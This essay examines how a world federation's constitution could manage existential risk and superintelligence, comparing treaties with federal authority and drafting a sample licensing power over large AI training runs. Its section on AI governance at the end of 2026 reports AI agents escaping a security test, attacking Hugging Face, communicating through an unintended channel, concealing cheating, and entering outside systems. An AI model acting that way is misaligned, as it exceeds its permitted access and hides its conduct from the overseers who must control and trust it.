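# Designing a constitution for a world federation to manage existential risk and superintelligence

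## What a world federation is and what its constitution would have to do

A world federation is a union of all or most of the world's countries in which a common government holds certain listed powers directly over people, while the member states keep every other power. No such federation exists. People have proposed one many times, usually in response to a war or the fear of one, and the atomic bomb prompted many more proposals. In 1947, for example, Albert Einstein urged the creation of a world government in an open letter to the UN General Assembly. Some writers have since come to the idea out of concern about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. They worry about nuclear war and engineered diseases, and increasingly about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual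 work.

Four proposals cover most of what drafters have attempted. In 1948 a University of Chicago committee led by the university's chancellor, Robert Maynard Hutchins, published the *Preliminary Draft of a World Constitution*, a complete new constitution offered as a basis for discussion rather than a text ready for signature. Ten years later, *World Peace Through World Law*, by the American lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, took the more cautious approach of revising the UN Charter article by article. It called for complete disarmament under world inspection, a world police force, and little else.

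The Constitution for the Federation of Earth came out of a series of assemblies convened by private campaigners. Delegates adopted it at Innsbruck in 1977, and later assemblies amended it, most recently in 1991. Its supporters still hold sessions of a Provisional World Parliament under it, but the parliament has no power over any state. Finally, Tony Czarnecki, an economist who founded the think tank Sustensis, proposes a Human Federation that would grow out of an existing organisation, preferably the European Union. He is the only one of these drafters who had superintelligence in mind, as shown by Federal Trust's *Preparing Humanity for coexistence with Superintelligence* (2019), the notice for a lecture on his plan. A drafter who looks to the older texts for guidance on AI must therefore infer it from rules about other dangers.

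### Who may command whom

People use the word "federation" loosely. The quickest way to define it is to take one power and ask who may give orders to whom. Suppose a company in Brazil trains AI models in its laboratory, and officials outside Brazil suspect one of the models of acting against its instructions and want to send an inspector.

A treaty organisation, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, can send inspectors to Brazil only because Brazil has agreed in a treaty to let them in. If Brazil breaks that promise, the organisation can complain and other states can impose sanctions, but nobody outside Brazil can give orders to a company there. Brazil can also leave. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors at the end of 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty a few days later.

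A confederation is a league of states with a standing central body whose decisions bind the member governments. That body could order Brazil to inspect the laboratory, and Brazil would have a legal duty to obey. But the body could not give orders to the laboratory directly, so the inspection would happen only if the Brazilian police carried it out. The United States worked this way in the 1780s under the Articles of Confederation. Congress could demand money from the states but could not tax their citizens, and the states often did not pay.

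In a world federation, an inspector with a warrant from a federal court can enter a laboratory in Brazil without the Brazilian government's permission. The government can take any objection to court. The laboratory's director must let the inspector in, and if she refuses, she is personally answerable to a federal judge. The inspector's authority is limited to the federation's enumerated powers, which are the powers the constitution assigns to it. If those powers cover dangerous AI but not wages, the inspector has no authority to investigate what the company pays its staff.

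A unitary world state could send the same inspector with the same warrant, but no list would limit its powers. The central government could also set the company's wages, and it could abolish the government of Brazil by an ordinary law, because regional governments would hold only the powers that the centre delegated to them.

Real unions mix federal and confederal forms. The European Union rests on treaties and any member may leave it, yet in competition cases European Commission officials search company offices themselves and fine the companies directly. For most other purposes, the Union depends on national authorities to carry out its law. A draft constitution can likewise be federal for one power and confederal for another, so the laboratory question is worth asking about each power separately.

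The difference between a treaty and a federation seems to matter more for reducing extinction risk than Jebari and Adler (2025) suggest. In *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, they use "world system of governance" for everything from a voluntary union of sovereign states to a centralised world state with a monopoly of force, and they regard these as quite similar for that purpose. But a government is most likely to turn an inspector away when it has something to gain from what goes on inside the laboratory, which is just when a treaty stops working. A federation addresses this problem by giving the inspector authority that a national government cannot revoke. The drawback is that Brazilians, for example, would be subject to an official whom their own government could not send home.

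### Two jobs and the conflict between them

The constitution would have to bring humanity through a transition period, the years of high risk, with as little harm as possible, and prepare it to govern itself alongside AI more capable than people. Czarnecki gives a similar pair of reasons for his Human Federation. In the Federal Trust notice, he wants a united humanity to get safely through the next several decades, and he wants people to create a superintelligence that inherits their values and democratic principles. His second reason concerns the AI's character. Preparing for self-government is a wider job, since people could have a perfectly friendly superintelligence and still lose the ability to run their own affairs.

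If an AI model in a laboratory has begun to copy itself onto outside machines, the safest rule is one that lets a single official enter that night, on suspicion alone, and switch off the computers, with the company free to object afterwards. Applied to every laboratory on earth, that rule creates an office whose holder decides which AI systems may exist anywhere. Ten years later, the holder may be corrupt or simply wrong about what people can safely allow. When one country makes such a mistake, other countries can do things differently, and critics can move there and argue from abroad. Under a world federation, there would be no other country to move to. This increases the danger of lock-in, a state of affairs that becomes practically impossible to reverse. A permanent world tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe, because it would destroy humanity's prospects even without causing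 extinction.

Amendment raises the same difficulty. To protect survival, a federation needs some rules that a frightened or greedy majority cannot relax, such as a ban on building certain pathogens. But people must also be able to rewrite rules if they are to govern themselves, because nobody yet knows what life beside superintelligence will require, and the drafters will guess wrong in places. Czarnecki's timetable makes this harder, since he wanted a deep reform of democracy by about 2030, while people might still control the maturing AI. Counting from the end of 2026, that leaves roughly four years, which is very little time to write rules that are hard to change.

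But survival does not always call for speed and concentrated authority. The international relations scholar Daniel Deudney, whose work Jebari and Adler summarise, thinks that states become safer by separating and slowing down the means of nuclear destruction. He proposes a federal institution in which several distinct authorities must agree before anyone can use nuclear weapons, and he rejects a single world state that would put them all under one authority's control.

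The number of parties who must consent to an action seems to depend on whether the harm comes from acting or from delay. Launching a missile should therefore require more consent than halting a runaway AI model. A drafter could make it faster to stop things than to start them. This would reduce the conflict but not remove it, because an official who can stop every AI project except one can in effect choose which project wins.

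### Whether the danger will pass

Anyone who speaks of a transition period assumes that the dangerous years will end. Writers on existential risk call this assumption the time of perils hypothesis, and Jebari and Adler divide it into two claims. The first is that the risk of extinction is higher now than it has ever been in human history. The second is that the risk will fall drastically and permanently if humanity survives a certain period, which they put at a few centuries.

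Few people dispute the claim about the present, but the claim about the future is much more controversial. Jebari and Adler report the philosopher David Thorstad's objection that the claim is extraordinary and that hardly anyone has defended it. Its supporters suggest that something like greater wisdom will reduce the risk, but they do not say how. The objection means that anyone who assumes the risk will fall has to argue for it, though it does not show that the risk will stay high.

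The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century at about 1 in 6. If the risk stayed at that level, the chance of surviving ten centuries would be (5/6)^10, or about 16%, which gives the 84% risk over a thousand years that Jebari and Adler cite. With a constant risk *r* per century, humanity would survive (1 − *r*)/*r* centuries on average, which is 5 when *r* = 1/6.

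Suppose a federation halves the risk in this century only, from 1 in 6 to 1 in 12, and the risk then returns to its old level. The expected number of centuries rises from 5 to 5.5, a gain of fifty years. Suppose instead that after this century the risk drops to 1 in 10,000 per century, with or without a federation. Then halving this century's risk raises the expected number of centuries from about 8,333 to about 9,167, a gain of more than 800 centuries.

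People alive today have good reason to want a lower risk whether the danger is temporary or permanent, and Jebari and Adler grant that preventing a catastrophe would still have considerable value if the danger never passed. But under a constitution for a temporary danger, people accept intrusive inspection and strong emergency powers on the understanding that these will end. If the risk never falls, that understanding would be false. A sunset clause, for example, ends a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. If the danger were permanent, either the power would lapse while people still needed it, or the legislature would keep renewing it, each time with a good reason, and the emergency regime would become the ordinary one.

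Jebari and Adler propose world government as the mechanism that Thorstad finds missing. They argue that it would reduce the risk of war between great powers, end the arms races that lead states to develop dangerous technology carelessly, and make it easier to act together against threats such as pandemics. Their example of carelessness is the Soviet biological weapons programme, which could produce up to 90 tons of weaponised smallpox and accidentally released anthrax spores in 1979. They also think, based on several theories of international relations, that a world government is likely to emerge. Alexander Wendt, one of the theorists they rely on, guesses that a world state will arrive within about 200 years.

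The account of arms races is persuasive within its scope. The forecast is weaker because it rests on theories that scholars of international relations dispute. Two hundred years is also a long time to wait if the worst danger comes from AI in the next few decades. Jebari and Adler say that the size of the reduction is difficult to predict, and they consider only extinction. A world government might make extinction less likely but permanent tyranny more likely, and their argument does not show whether existential risk as a whole would fall.

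If risk falls because a world government keeps the great powers from arming against each other, it stays low only as long as that government lasts. The government's authority to prevent such arming would therefore have to be permanent, and only the additional powers for getting through the transition period could expire. A drafter who answers Thorstad this way has to separate the two kinds of power from the beginning and keep the permanent ones mild enough for people to live under indefinitely.

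### How countries govern AI at the end of 2026

Several times in 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, entered computer systems without authorisation. In July, an agent running on models of the American company OpenAI escaped from a security test, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Cameron, 2026, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*). The UN's scientific panel on AI later examined the case and found that around 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal tool not intended for that purpose, and that agents had concealed attempts to cheat in the test (dpa-AFX, *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*). In September, OpenAI's competitor Anthropic found a fourth case of its own model getting into outside systems (Muncaster, 2026,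 *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*).

None of this came close to threatening human survival, and people did stop the attack on Hugging Face. But the panel defines loss of control as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. According to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, it does not think stopping this attack shows that people can keep agents under control.

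The problem is also international. OpenAI's agents also hacked an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. In the same article, the researcher Christopher LaRoche points out that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

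The American response has been an accord between the White House and AI companies, announced on 29 September, on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The White House gave deadlines after a meeting on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the six signatories, all American (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic), agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The administration uses "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general, so the accord's title does not mean that it deals specifically with AI far beyond human ability.

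In September, President Trump and President Xi agreed to set up a hotline between the United States and China for AI incidents and to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asks whether the text defines an "incident" and who sits at each end of the line. After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government has explained how this would work in practice, as Udinmwen (2026) noted at the end of that month in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

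It is hard to tell how much further the two would go. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But he told Fox News the same week that both leaders want regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

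The UN has two bodies for AI, which the General Assembly established in August 2025. The scientific panel assesses what is known about the technology, and an annual Global Dialogue brings governments together to coordinate their approaches, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026). The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July, days before the first Dialogue in Geneva. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, as saying at the release that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. By November new co-chairs were preparing a second Dialogue, according to Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

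If the laboratory in Brazil caused alarm tomorrow, the UN panel could write about it and Brazil's government could discuss it at the next Dialogue. If the laboratory were in California, it might have an auditor hired by its owner, and Washington might telephone Beijing. None of these arrangements would give a foreign or international official the right to enter. In September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must remain under human control and indicated a need for an independent supervisory body. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, drew attention to a call for states to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification, dpa-AFX reported. If states created such an institution in the usual way, it would be a treaty organisation, and its inspectors would still need Brazil's consent.

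## Choosing the powers the federation needs

A drafter has to consider each danger separately, because an inspector who needs a government's consent is good enough for some dangers and useless against others. The usual guide is subsidiarity, the rule that the lowest level of government able to handle a matter should decide it, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to give a power to the federation. For each danger, the drafter first asks whether a treaty between governments would be enough. If not, an international agency with its own staff and property might be. The constitution needs to give federal officials direct authority over people only if both would fail.

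The powers the federation needs to prevent a catastrophe depend mostly on how many people could cause it, how easily outsiders could see them preparing it, how much time others would have to react, and whether a government would gain by protecting those responsible.

Nuclear weapons are fairly easy to monitor. A bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are hard to make, and only nine states have the weapons. An agency that tracked or owned the material could probably stop new countries from building bombs. Eliminating existing weapons is harder, because a government with an army could keep inspectors out of its missile bases even if they had a court warrant. The federation's power to disarm such a government would therefore depend on its arrangements for commanding armed forces.

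An engineered pathogen could come out of an ordinary laboratory. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned such weapons since 1975 but created no inspectorate, and the Soviet programme that Jebari and Adler describe continued in breach of it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that control might be easier if a few closely monitored companies made DNA to order, so that nobody else needed a synthesis machine. If a treaty asked each government to license these companies, a single country with lax rules could still supply customers everywhere. The minimum effective power may be federal licensing of DNA synthesis and of the laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens, with all other biology left to the member states.

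Training the most capable AI models takes thousands of specialised chips, in buildings that use as much electricity as a small city, so outsiders can detect it much as they can detect a uranium plant. But private companies do most of the training, their governments want them to beat their rivals, and a thief can copy a finished model. Under a treaty, the US government would police American laboratories and the Chinese government would police Chinese ones. Whether a treaty is enough for AI depends largely on whether each government could check that the other was doing so.

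### Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom offers the most general argument for strong powers. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (mixed), but none has been black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if physicists in the 1930s had found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Even if a government had closed every physics department and confiscated every window pane, the secret would still have got out, and a few of the millions of people then able to destroy a city would have done it.

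Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and the world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely. Many act for their own gain, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom sets the threshold for devastation well below extinction, at the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over ten years.

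The powers the federation needs depend on who could cause a catastrophe. If almost anyone could, the police would have to stop people before they acted, which Bostrom calls preventive policing. If only a few governments could, for example because a new weapon gave victory to whoever struck first, the world would need a body able to make every government stand down, which he calls global governance. Watching citizens would achieve little in that case. If millions of people each gained a little from an activity that was ruinous in total, as in a much worse version of global warming, a global body would have to hold every state to its share of the cuts. Individuals would not need close surveillance, because the damage would build up slowly and courts could punish polluters afterwards. A cheap method of making a pandemic virus would call for both preventive policing and global governance, since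 one state that declined to police its own laboratories would endanger everybody.

Bostrom sketches an extreme form of preventive policing, which he calls the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone would wear a device around the neck with cameras and microphones, software would examine the recordings in real time, and officers would step in when it flagged something suspicious. He estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of world GDP. Because it would take many years to build, and someone could publish a recipe for mass destruction at any time, waiting until the danger is plain could mean acting too late. He considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off, but admits that this would give later rulers a ready-made tool for tyranny.

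Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, and he leaves most of the case against surveillance and global government to others. His argument supports only the powers needed to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns and to settle disputes in which failure would devastate civilisation. It gives no reason to put wages or schools under a world government. It also doesn't strictly require a federation, since Bostrom notes that one dominant superpower could in theory impose the same order. A drafter who prefers a federation has to add the premise that people should be able to vote out whoever holds these powers and take them to court.

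In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson writes that he has not seen any data series showing that small groups can do more damage than they used to. He cites Anders Sandberg, who compared the lethality of weapons per dollar and found assault rifles and nuclear weapons about equal. This counts against the view that the world is already becoming more vulnerable. It counts less against Bostrom, because his claim is about a technology nobody has invented yet, and past weapons are poor evidence about that. Hanson's argument that rules made for extreme cases tend to be bad rules seems more useful to a drafter. He adds that people can imagine equally extreme cases in which too much government causes the disaster.

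Another objection, raised in *on the vulnerable world hypothesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. Bostrom replies that he finds it plausible that more than one person in a million cannot be deterred, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. But most of them would have no laboratory or team, so their number matters only if destruction becomes very easy. Bostrom and his critics disagree mainly about whether it will, and counting malicious people cannot settle that.

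In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that researchers should first map which lines of research lead to dangerous technologies. He also suspects that totalitarian rule produces people who want to destroy civilisation. His main example is a character in a Chinese novel who turns against humanity after Red Guards kill her father, so the evidence is weak. The mechanism is still worth a drafter's attention, because if surveillance stopped nine out of ten attackers but made attackers ten times as common, nobody would be safer.

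Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, object to treating existential risk as a matter of security. They argue that a threat is direct and looming, whereas a risk is only a condition that might lead to harm later. A government that may take exceptional measures against every such condition will always have a reason to use them. They also fear that powerful countries would pass off their own interests as humanity's. A drafter can partly meet this objection by granting powers over specific acts, such as making a listed virus or training a model without a licence, rather than over "existential risk". A judge can decide whether someone has committed one of those acts much more easily than tell a frightened government that a risk is too small to justify its measures.

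### Whether a treaty or an agency would be enough

In 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, it proposed an unusually powerful international agency. The idea came from the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer did most to shape, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Bernard Baruch, a veteran presidential adviser, presented the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June, in a speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946).

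Baruch's International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could endanger world security, and it would take control of the world's uranium and thorium. It would license and inspect all other atomic activities, and only its scientists could do research on atomic explosives. Ownership would make inspection simpler. Nobody else could lawfully run a dangerous plant, so an inspector who found someone doing so would not have to work out what they intended.

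Baruch also wanted governments to fix severe penalties in advance for offences such as making bomb material or seizing one of the Authority's plants. He insisted that no great power should be able to veto punishment. He thought a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the controls were working.

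Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed starting instead with an agreement to "ban production and utilization of atomic weapons", as quoted in an American diplomatic telegram (Smith 1946), and to destroy existing stocks. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned Baruch's plan as a device for keeping the American monopoly, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. By November, Molotov and Stalin had accepted permanent international inspection, but under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report went no further, because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council.

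Stalin had started a crash programme to build an atomic bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko later said he was certain that Stalin would not have given it up. The Baruch Plan therefore seems to have failed because neither side would go without the bomb while the other might have it, and both would probably have refused a full federation for the same reason. The plan was itself close to a federation with power over a single subject, since it would have given an authority control of the world's uranium, and Baruch suggested that the UN could enforce that authority's rules against individuals on the principles of the Nuremberg trials.

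*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, is a full draft treaty for AI. It would halt progress towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary, through a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition's Executive Council would at first consist of those two countries alone. The treaty measures the size of a training run in operations, the arithmetical steps that the chips perform. The coalition would ban runs above 10^24 operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) and would have to approve and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. The ban is strict enough to cover DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about four times the permitted maximum to train.

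Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a common type of AI chip, would have to keep the chips in a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, by a rough calculation, would need several years to perform 10^24 operations. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips. Governments would look for hidden chips using sales records, electricity consumption, intelligence work, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. They would also prohibit some research into better training methods and interview researchers to check compliance. The coalition would first respond to violators with diplomacy and sanctions, and its members could then escalate to disrupting the violators' projects in other ways.

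Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, argued for a similar prohibition in Persuasion in June 2026. He points out that the industry depends on very few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds. In September, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments not to wait for another warning. The narrow supply chain is perhaps the best argument for a treaty. If a few countries can deny chips to everyone else, they may not need authority over a laboratory in Brazil, because the laboratory will never get the hardware.

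Governments could also agree on a treaty much sooner than on a world constitution, and a treaty would not create a world government that someone could capture. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement does not yet have the political will it needs, but a federation has even less.

The coalition would struggle to enforce its rules because it could punish Brazil but not the director of a Brazilian laboratory. If sanctions failed, it could only turn to sabotage or force against the country. Alexander Hamilton made the same objection to the American confederation in 1787, arguing that a government that cannot reach individuals through its courts has to use an army against states. Punishing the coalition's leading members would be even harder. If an American company broke the rules with Washington's approval, China could threaten the United States or start its own project, and neither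 would be safe.

### What it costs to leave countries out

A treaty and a federation might also cover different numbers of countries. To see how much that matters, suppose, using invented figures, that twenty jurisdictions each have a 0.1% chance per year of causing a global catastrophe. Over 50 years, or 1,000 jurisdiction-years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.999^1000, about 63%. If controls cut the yearly chance by 90% in all twenty, it falls to 1 − 0.9999^1000, about 9.5%.

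If two of the twenty stay outside and keep their old rate, the chance becomes 1 − (0.9999^900 × 0.999^100), or about 17%, and the two outsiders contribute more than half of it. Stricter inspection of the other eighteen cannot make up for this, because even if it reduced their risk to zero, the total would still be about 9.5%, about the same as with 90% control in all twenty.

The calculation assumes that the chance of a catastrophe starting in one jurisdiction doesn't depend on what happens in the others. But real hazards often have a common cause, such as a stolen AI model that spreads everywhere at once. In the extreme case, a single event each year affects all the jurisdictions together. It has a 0.1% chance of being severe enough to cause a catastrophe if any jurisdiction lacks controls, and a 0.01% chance of being severe enough to cause one even if they all have controls.

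| Chance of a catastrophe in 50 years | Independent causes | One common cause |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 63% | 4.9% |
| Controls in all twenty | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| Controls in eighteen | 17% | 4.9% |

If the risks have a common cause, the overall risk is much lower, because the twenty chances no longer accumulate. But the two outsiders then cancel the whole benefit of the controls, because the catastrophe can begin in a single place.

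If the eighteen tighten their rules, dangerous work may move to the two outsiders, which have no rules, and raise their own rate too. If half of the risk that the eighteen eliminated reappeared in those two, each would have a yearly chance of about 0.5%. The total over 50 years would then be about 45%, assuming independent causes.

These results favour a federation only if it would control risks better than a treaty or cover more countries. If the causes are independent and no work moves between countries, a treaty that all twenty countries joined would match the federation of eighteen if it cut each member's yearly risk by 81%, compared with the federation's 90%. An advocate of federation therefore has to show either that direct authority greatly improves compliance or that the major powers would join.

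### Short and long lists of powers

Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn proposed a short list of powers. Their revised UN Charter would let the world organisation oversee disarmament, carry out inspections, run a police force, try offenders and raise money for this work, but do little else. Governments are more likely to accept a short list, because countries that disagree about economics or religion can still agree not to attack each other. A short list also gives officials fewer powers to abuse.

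Clark and Sohn wrote in 1958, when the main danger came from weapons. A company that trains a superintelligence to sell it is not arming anyone, so an inspector looking for weapons would have no grounds to inspect its laboratory.

The Chicago committee proposed much broader powers. Its *Preliminary Draft of a World Constitution* (Hutchins, Borgese and colleagues, 1948) gave the world government 19 powers and reserved all others to the member states and nations. Some concern peace, including the powers to limit members' weapons and to pass laws that bind individuals as well as communities. Others let the government levy taxes, issue money and control credit, approve migration laws, and regulate any commerce "affected with federal interest". The committee included these because it thought peace depends on justice. A world police force that disarmed everyone but did nothing about poverty would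 protect the people who already had the most.

That argument has moral force, and poorer countries may well refuse to join a federation that does nothing about poverty. But vague economic powers tend to grow. The American constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states. In 1942, the Supreme Court held that this power allowed federal officials to penalise a farmer for growing too much wheat, even though he meant to use some of it on his own farm. A world court might read "federal interest" as broadly.

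The Constitution for the Federation of Earth goes further still. In the excerpts that Countercurrents published, Article 4 lists 41 powers, from eliminating weapons of mass destruction to running wildlife preserves and a world university system. One power would cover AI, though it does not mention AI by name. It would let the world government examine any new technology with consequences across borders and impose whatever controls it found necessary to prevent widespread harm. The last power would let the government serve humanity's needs in any way that national and local governments cannot. Article 2 limits the government to the powers defined in the constitution, but this last power makes that limit almost meaningless, because the world parliament could call nearly any problem too big for a nation.

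A clause of this kind could still be useful. If Bostrom is right that nobody can predict the next dangerous invention, a closed list will one day lack the power that people most need. The constitution could let the legislature add a named hazard to the list by a large majority, with a court to check that the hazard is real and that the member states cannot handle it themselves. Each addition would lapse after five years unless the legislature voted for it again.

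The Italian legal philosopher Luigi Ferrajoli doubts that the world needs a government. His 2022 draft Constitution of the Earth distinguishes institutions of government, which make political choices, from institutions of guarantee, which secure rights that no majority may take away. He would keep political choices mainly at the national and local level, where voters can follow them. At the world level he wants guarantees: a health service and schools for everyone, courts with power over states, a ban on weapons, and common ownership of vital goods such as water.

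A rights-based constitution clearly lowers the risk of lock-in, since a would-be tyrant could do much less with a world health service than with a world executive. Ferrajoli's distinction also lets a drafter test whether each power involves applying a right or choosing between goods. Licensing AI training requires a choice between goods, because someone has to decide how much danger is acceptable in return for new medicines, and people who value safety and progress differently will disagree. By Ferrajoli's reasoning that is a political choice, so the officials who make it should answer to voters. A rights-based constitution would either leave the choice to national governments or give it to experts whom nobody can vote out.

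A short list of named hazards seems the best starting point for the federation's two jobs, with stronger powers over each hazard than Clark and Sohn gave over weapons alone. This approach follows from Bostrom's argument and leaves members free to disagree about everything else.

### A sample power over AI training

In plain words, a power over very large AI training runs might read like this:

1. Nobody, including a government, may use more than 10^25 operations to train an AI model without a federal licence.
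2. The federal AI commission must decide on an application within 60 days. It must grant the licence if the applicant shows that it can halt the run, protect the model from theft and test it for a published list of dangers. If the commission refuses, it must give its reasons in writing.
3. A federal inspector with a judge's warrant may enter any place where there is good reason to suspect an unlicensed run. If waiting for a warrant would be dangerous, the inspector may halt the run immediately, but the owner may restart it after 72 hours unless a judge forbids it.
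4. Anyone who fails to get a licence, or whose run an inspector halts, may appeal to a federal court, which must decide within 30 days. If the commission or the inspector acted unlawfully, the federation pays for the loss.
5. A person who knowingly starts an unlicensed run commits a federal crime and may go to prison for up to ten years. The company may have to pay up to a tenth of its yearly revenue. An order from a national government is no defence.
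6. A tax on the sale of AI chips pays for the commission, which may not take money from licence fees or from member governments.

The numbers are placeholders, but some of the choices matter. Items 2 and 3 make it faster to stop a run than to start one. Item 5 applies to the laboratory director personally, whereas the treaty coalition had no power over her. Item 6 is included because officials paid from licence fees would have a reason to grant licences, and member governments could withhold money from a commission that depended on them, as the American states once did to Congress.

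Item 1 would fail within a few years. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of three every year, as researchers find better methods. Suppose that a model able to help design a pandemic virus takes just over 10^25 operations when the constitution comes into force. At that rate, an equally capable model would take about 4 × 10^22 operations five years later, a 243-fold reduction. A company that once needed 10,000 chips could do the work with about 41 in a rented office. An inspector who found them could not stop the work, because it would be legal.

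Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

Baruch saw a similar problem with atomic energy. He said that the line between dangerous and harmless activities would need constant re-examination, and that only an authority at the forefront of research could draw it. The EU's AI law already allows some adjustment of this kind. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can change that figure without a new law. The sample clause could likewise require a licence for any training run likely to produce a model with listed dangerous abilities, and let the federation's commission publish a new figure each year as a guide to which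 runs need one.

But lowering the threshold to follow the trend would bring more and more people under inspection. After ten years it would be about 1.7 × 10^20 operations, which a good home computer could perform in about a month. By then the AI clause would have become the preventive policing that Bostrom describes. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. This is their main reason for restricting research into better training methods, so that the threshold would not have to fall. Such restrictions would also let officials decide what scientists may study, a power at least as open to abuse as the power to search someone's home.

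The constitution could set a floor of, say, 10^23 operations and require the commission to get a vote of the legislature before going below it. Each such vote would expire after a few years. If the trend held, the commission would reach the floor a little over four years after it began work. The legislature would then have to decide in public whether to restrict research, inspect much smaller computers, or accept that some dangerous models would go unlicensed.

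## Dividing seats and votes among countries and people

Before a legislature can vote on an AI threshold, the constitution has to specify who sits in it and how much each vote counts. The two simplest rules are to give each country one vote, which lets countries with a small share of the world's population decide for everyone, or to allocate votes by population, which gives control to a handful of countries.

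The UN General Assembly gives each country one vote, so Nauru, with about 13,000 people, has the same voting power as China, with 1.4 billion. Oughton's *Summary of Schwartzberg's Transforming the UN System* calculates that 129 countries with only 8% of the world's people could pass a resolution by a two-thirds majority, and that 65 countries with less than 1% could block one. The rule also rewards countries for splitting up. Czechoslovakia doubled its voting power when it became two states in 1993 (Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff, 2020, *The General Assembly*). This does limited harm as long as most Assembly resolutions are not binding. Grenville Clark thought that the great powers of 1945 accepted equal votes because they wanted the Assembly to do little more than advise. But if a world legislature used the same rule, China would be unlikely to admit inspectors approved by countries with only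 8% of the world's people.

One person, one vote has the opposite fault. The UN estimates that in 2025 India has 1,464 million of the world's 8,232 million people and China has 1,416 million. Together they would hold 35% of the seats, enough to block anything that needed a two-thirds majority. Adding the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil would bring the share to 51%, so those seven could pass ordinary laws against the wishes of the other 186 countries. The Campaign for a UN Parliamentary Assembly calculates in *To what extent would populous countries like India and China be able ...* that the 128 least populous states would share about 8% of the seats. Under equal voting, almost the same countries could outvote everyone else.

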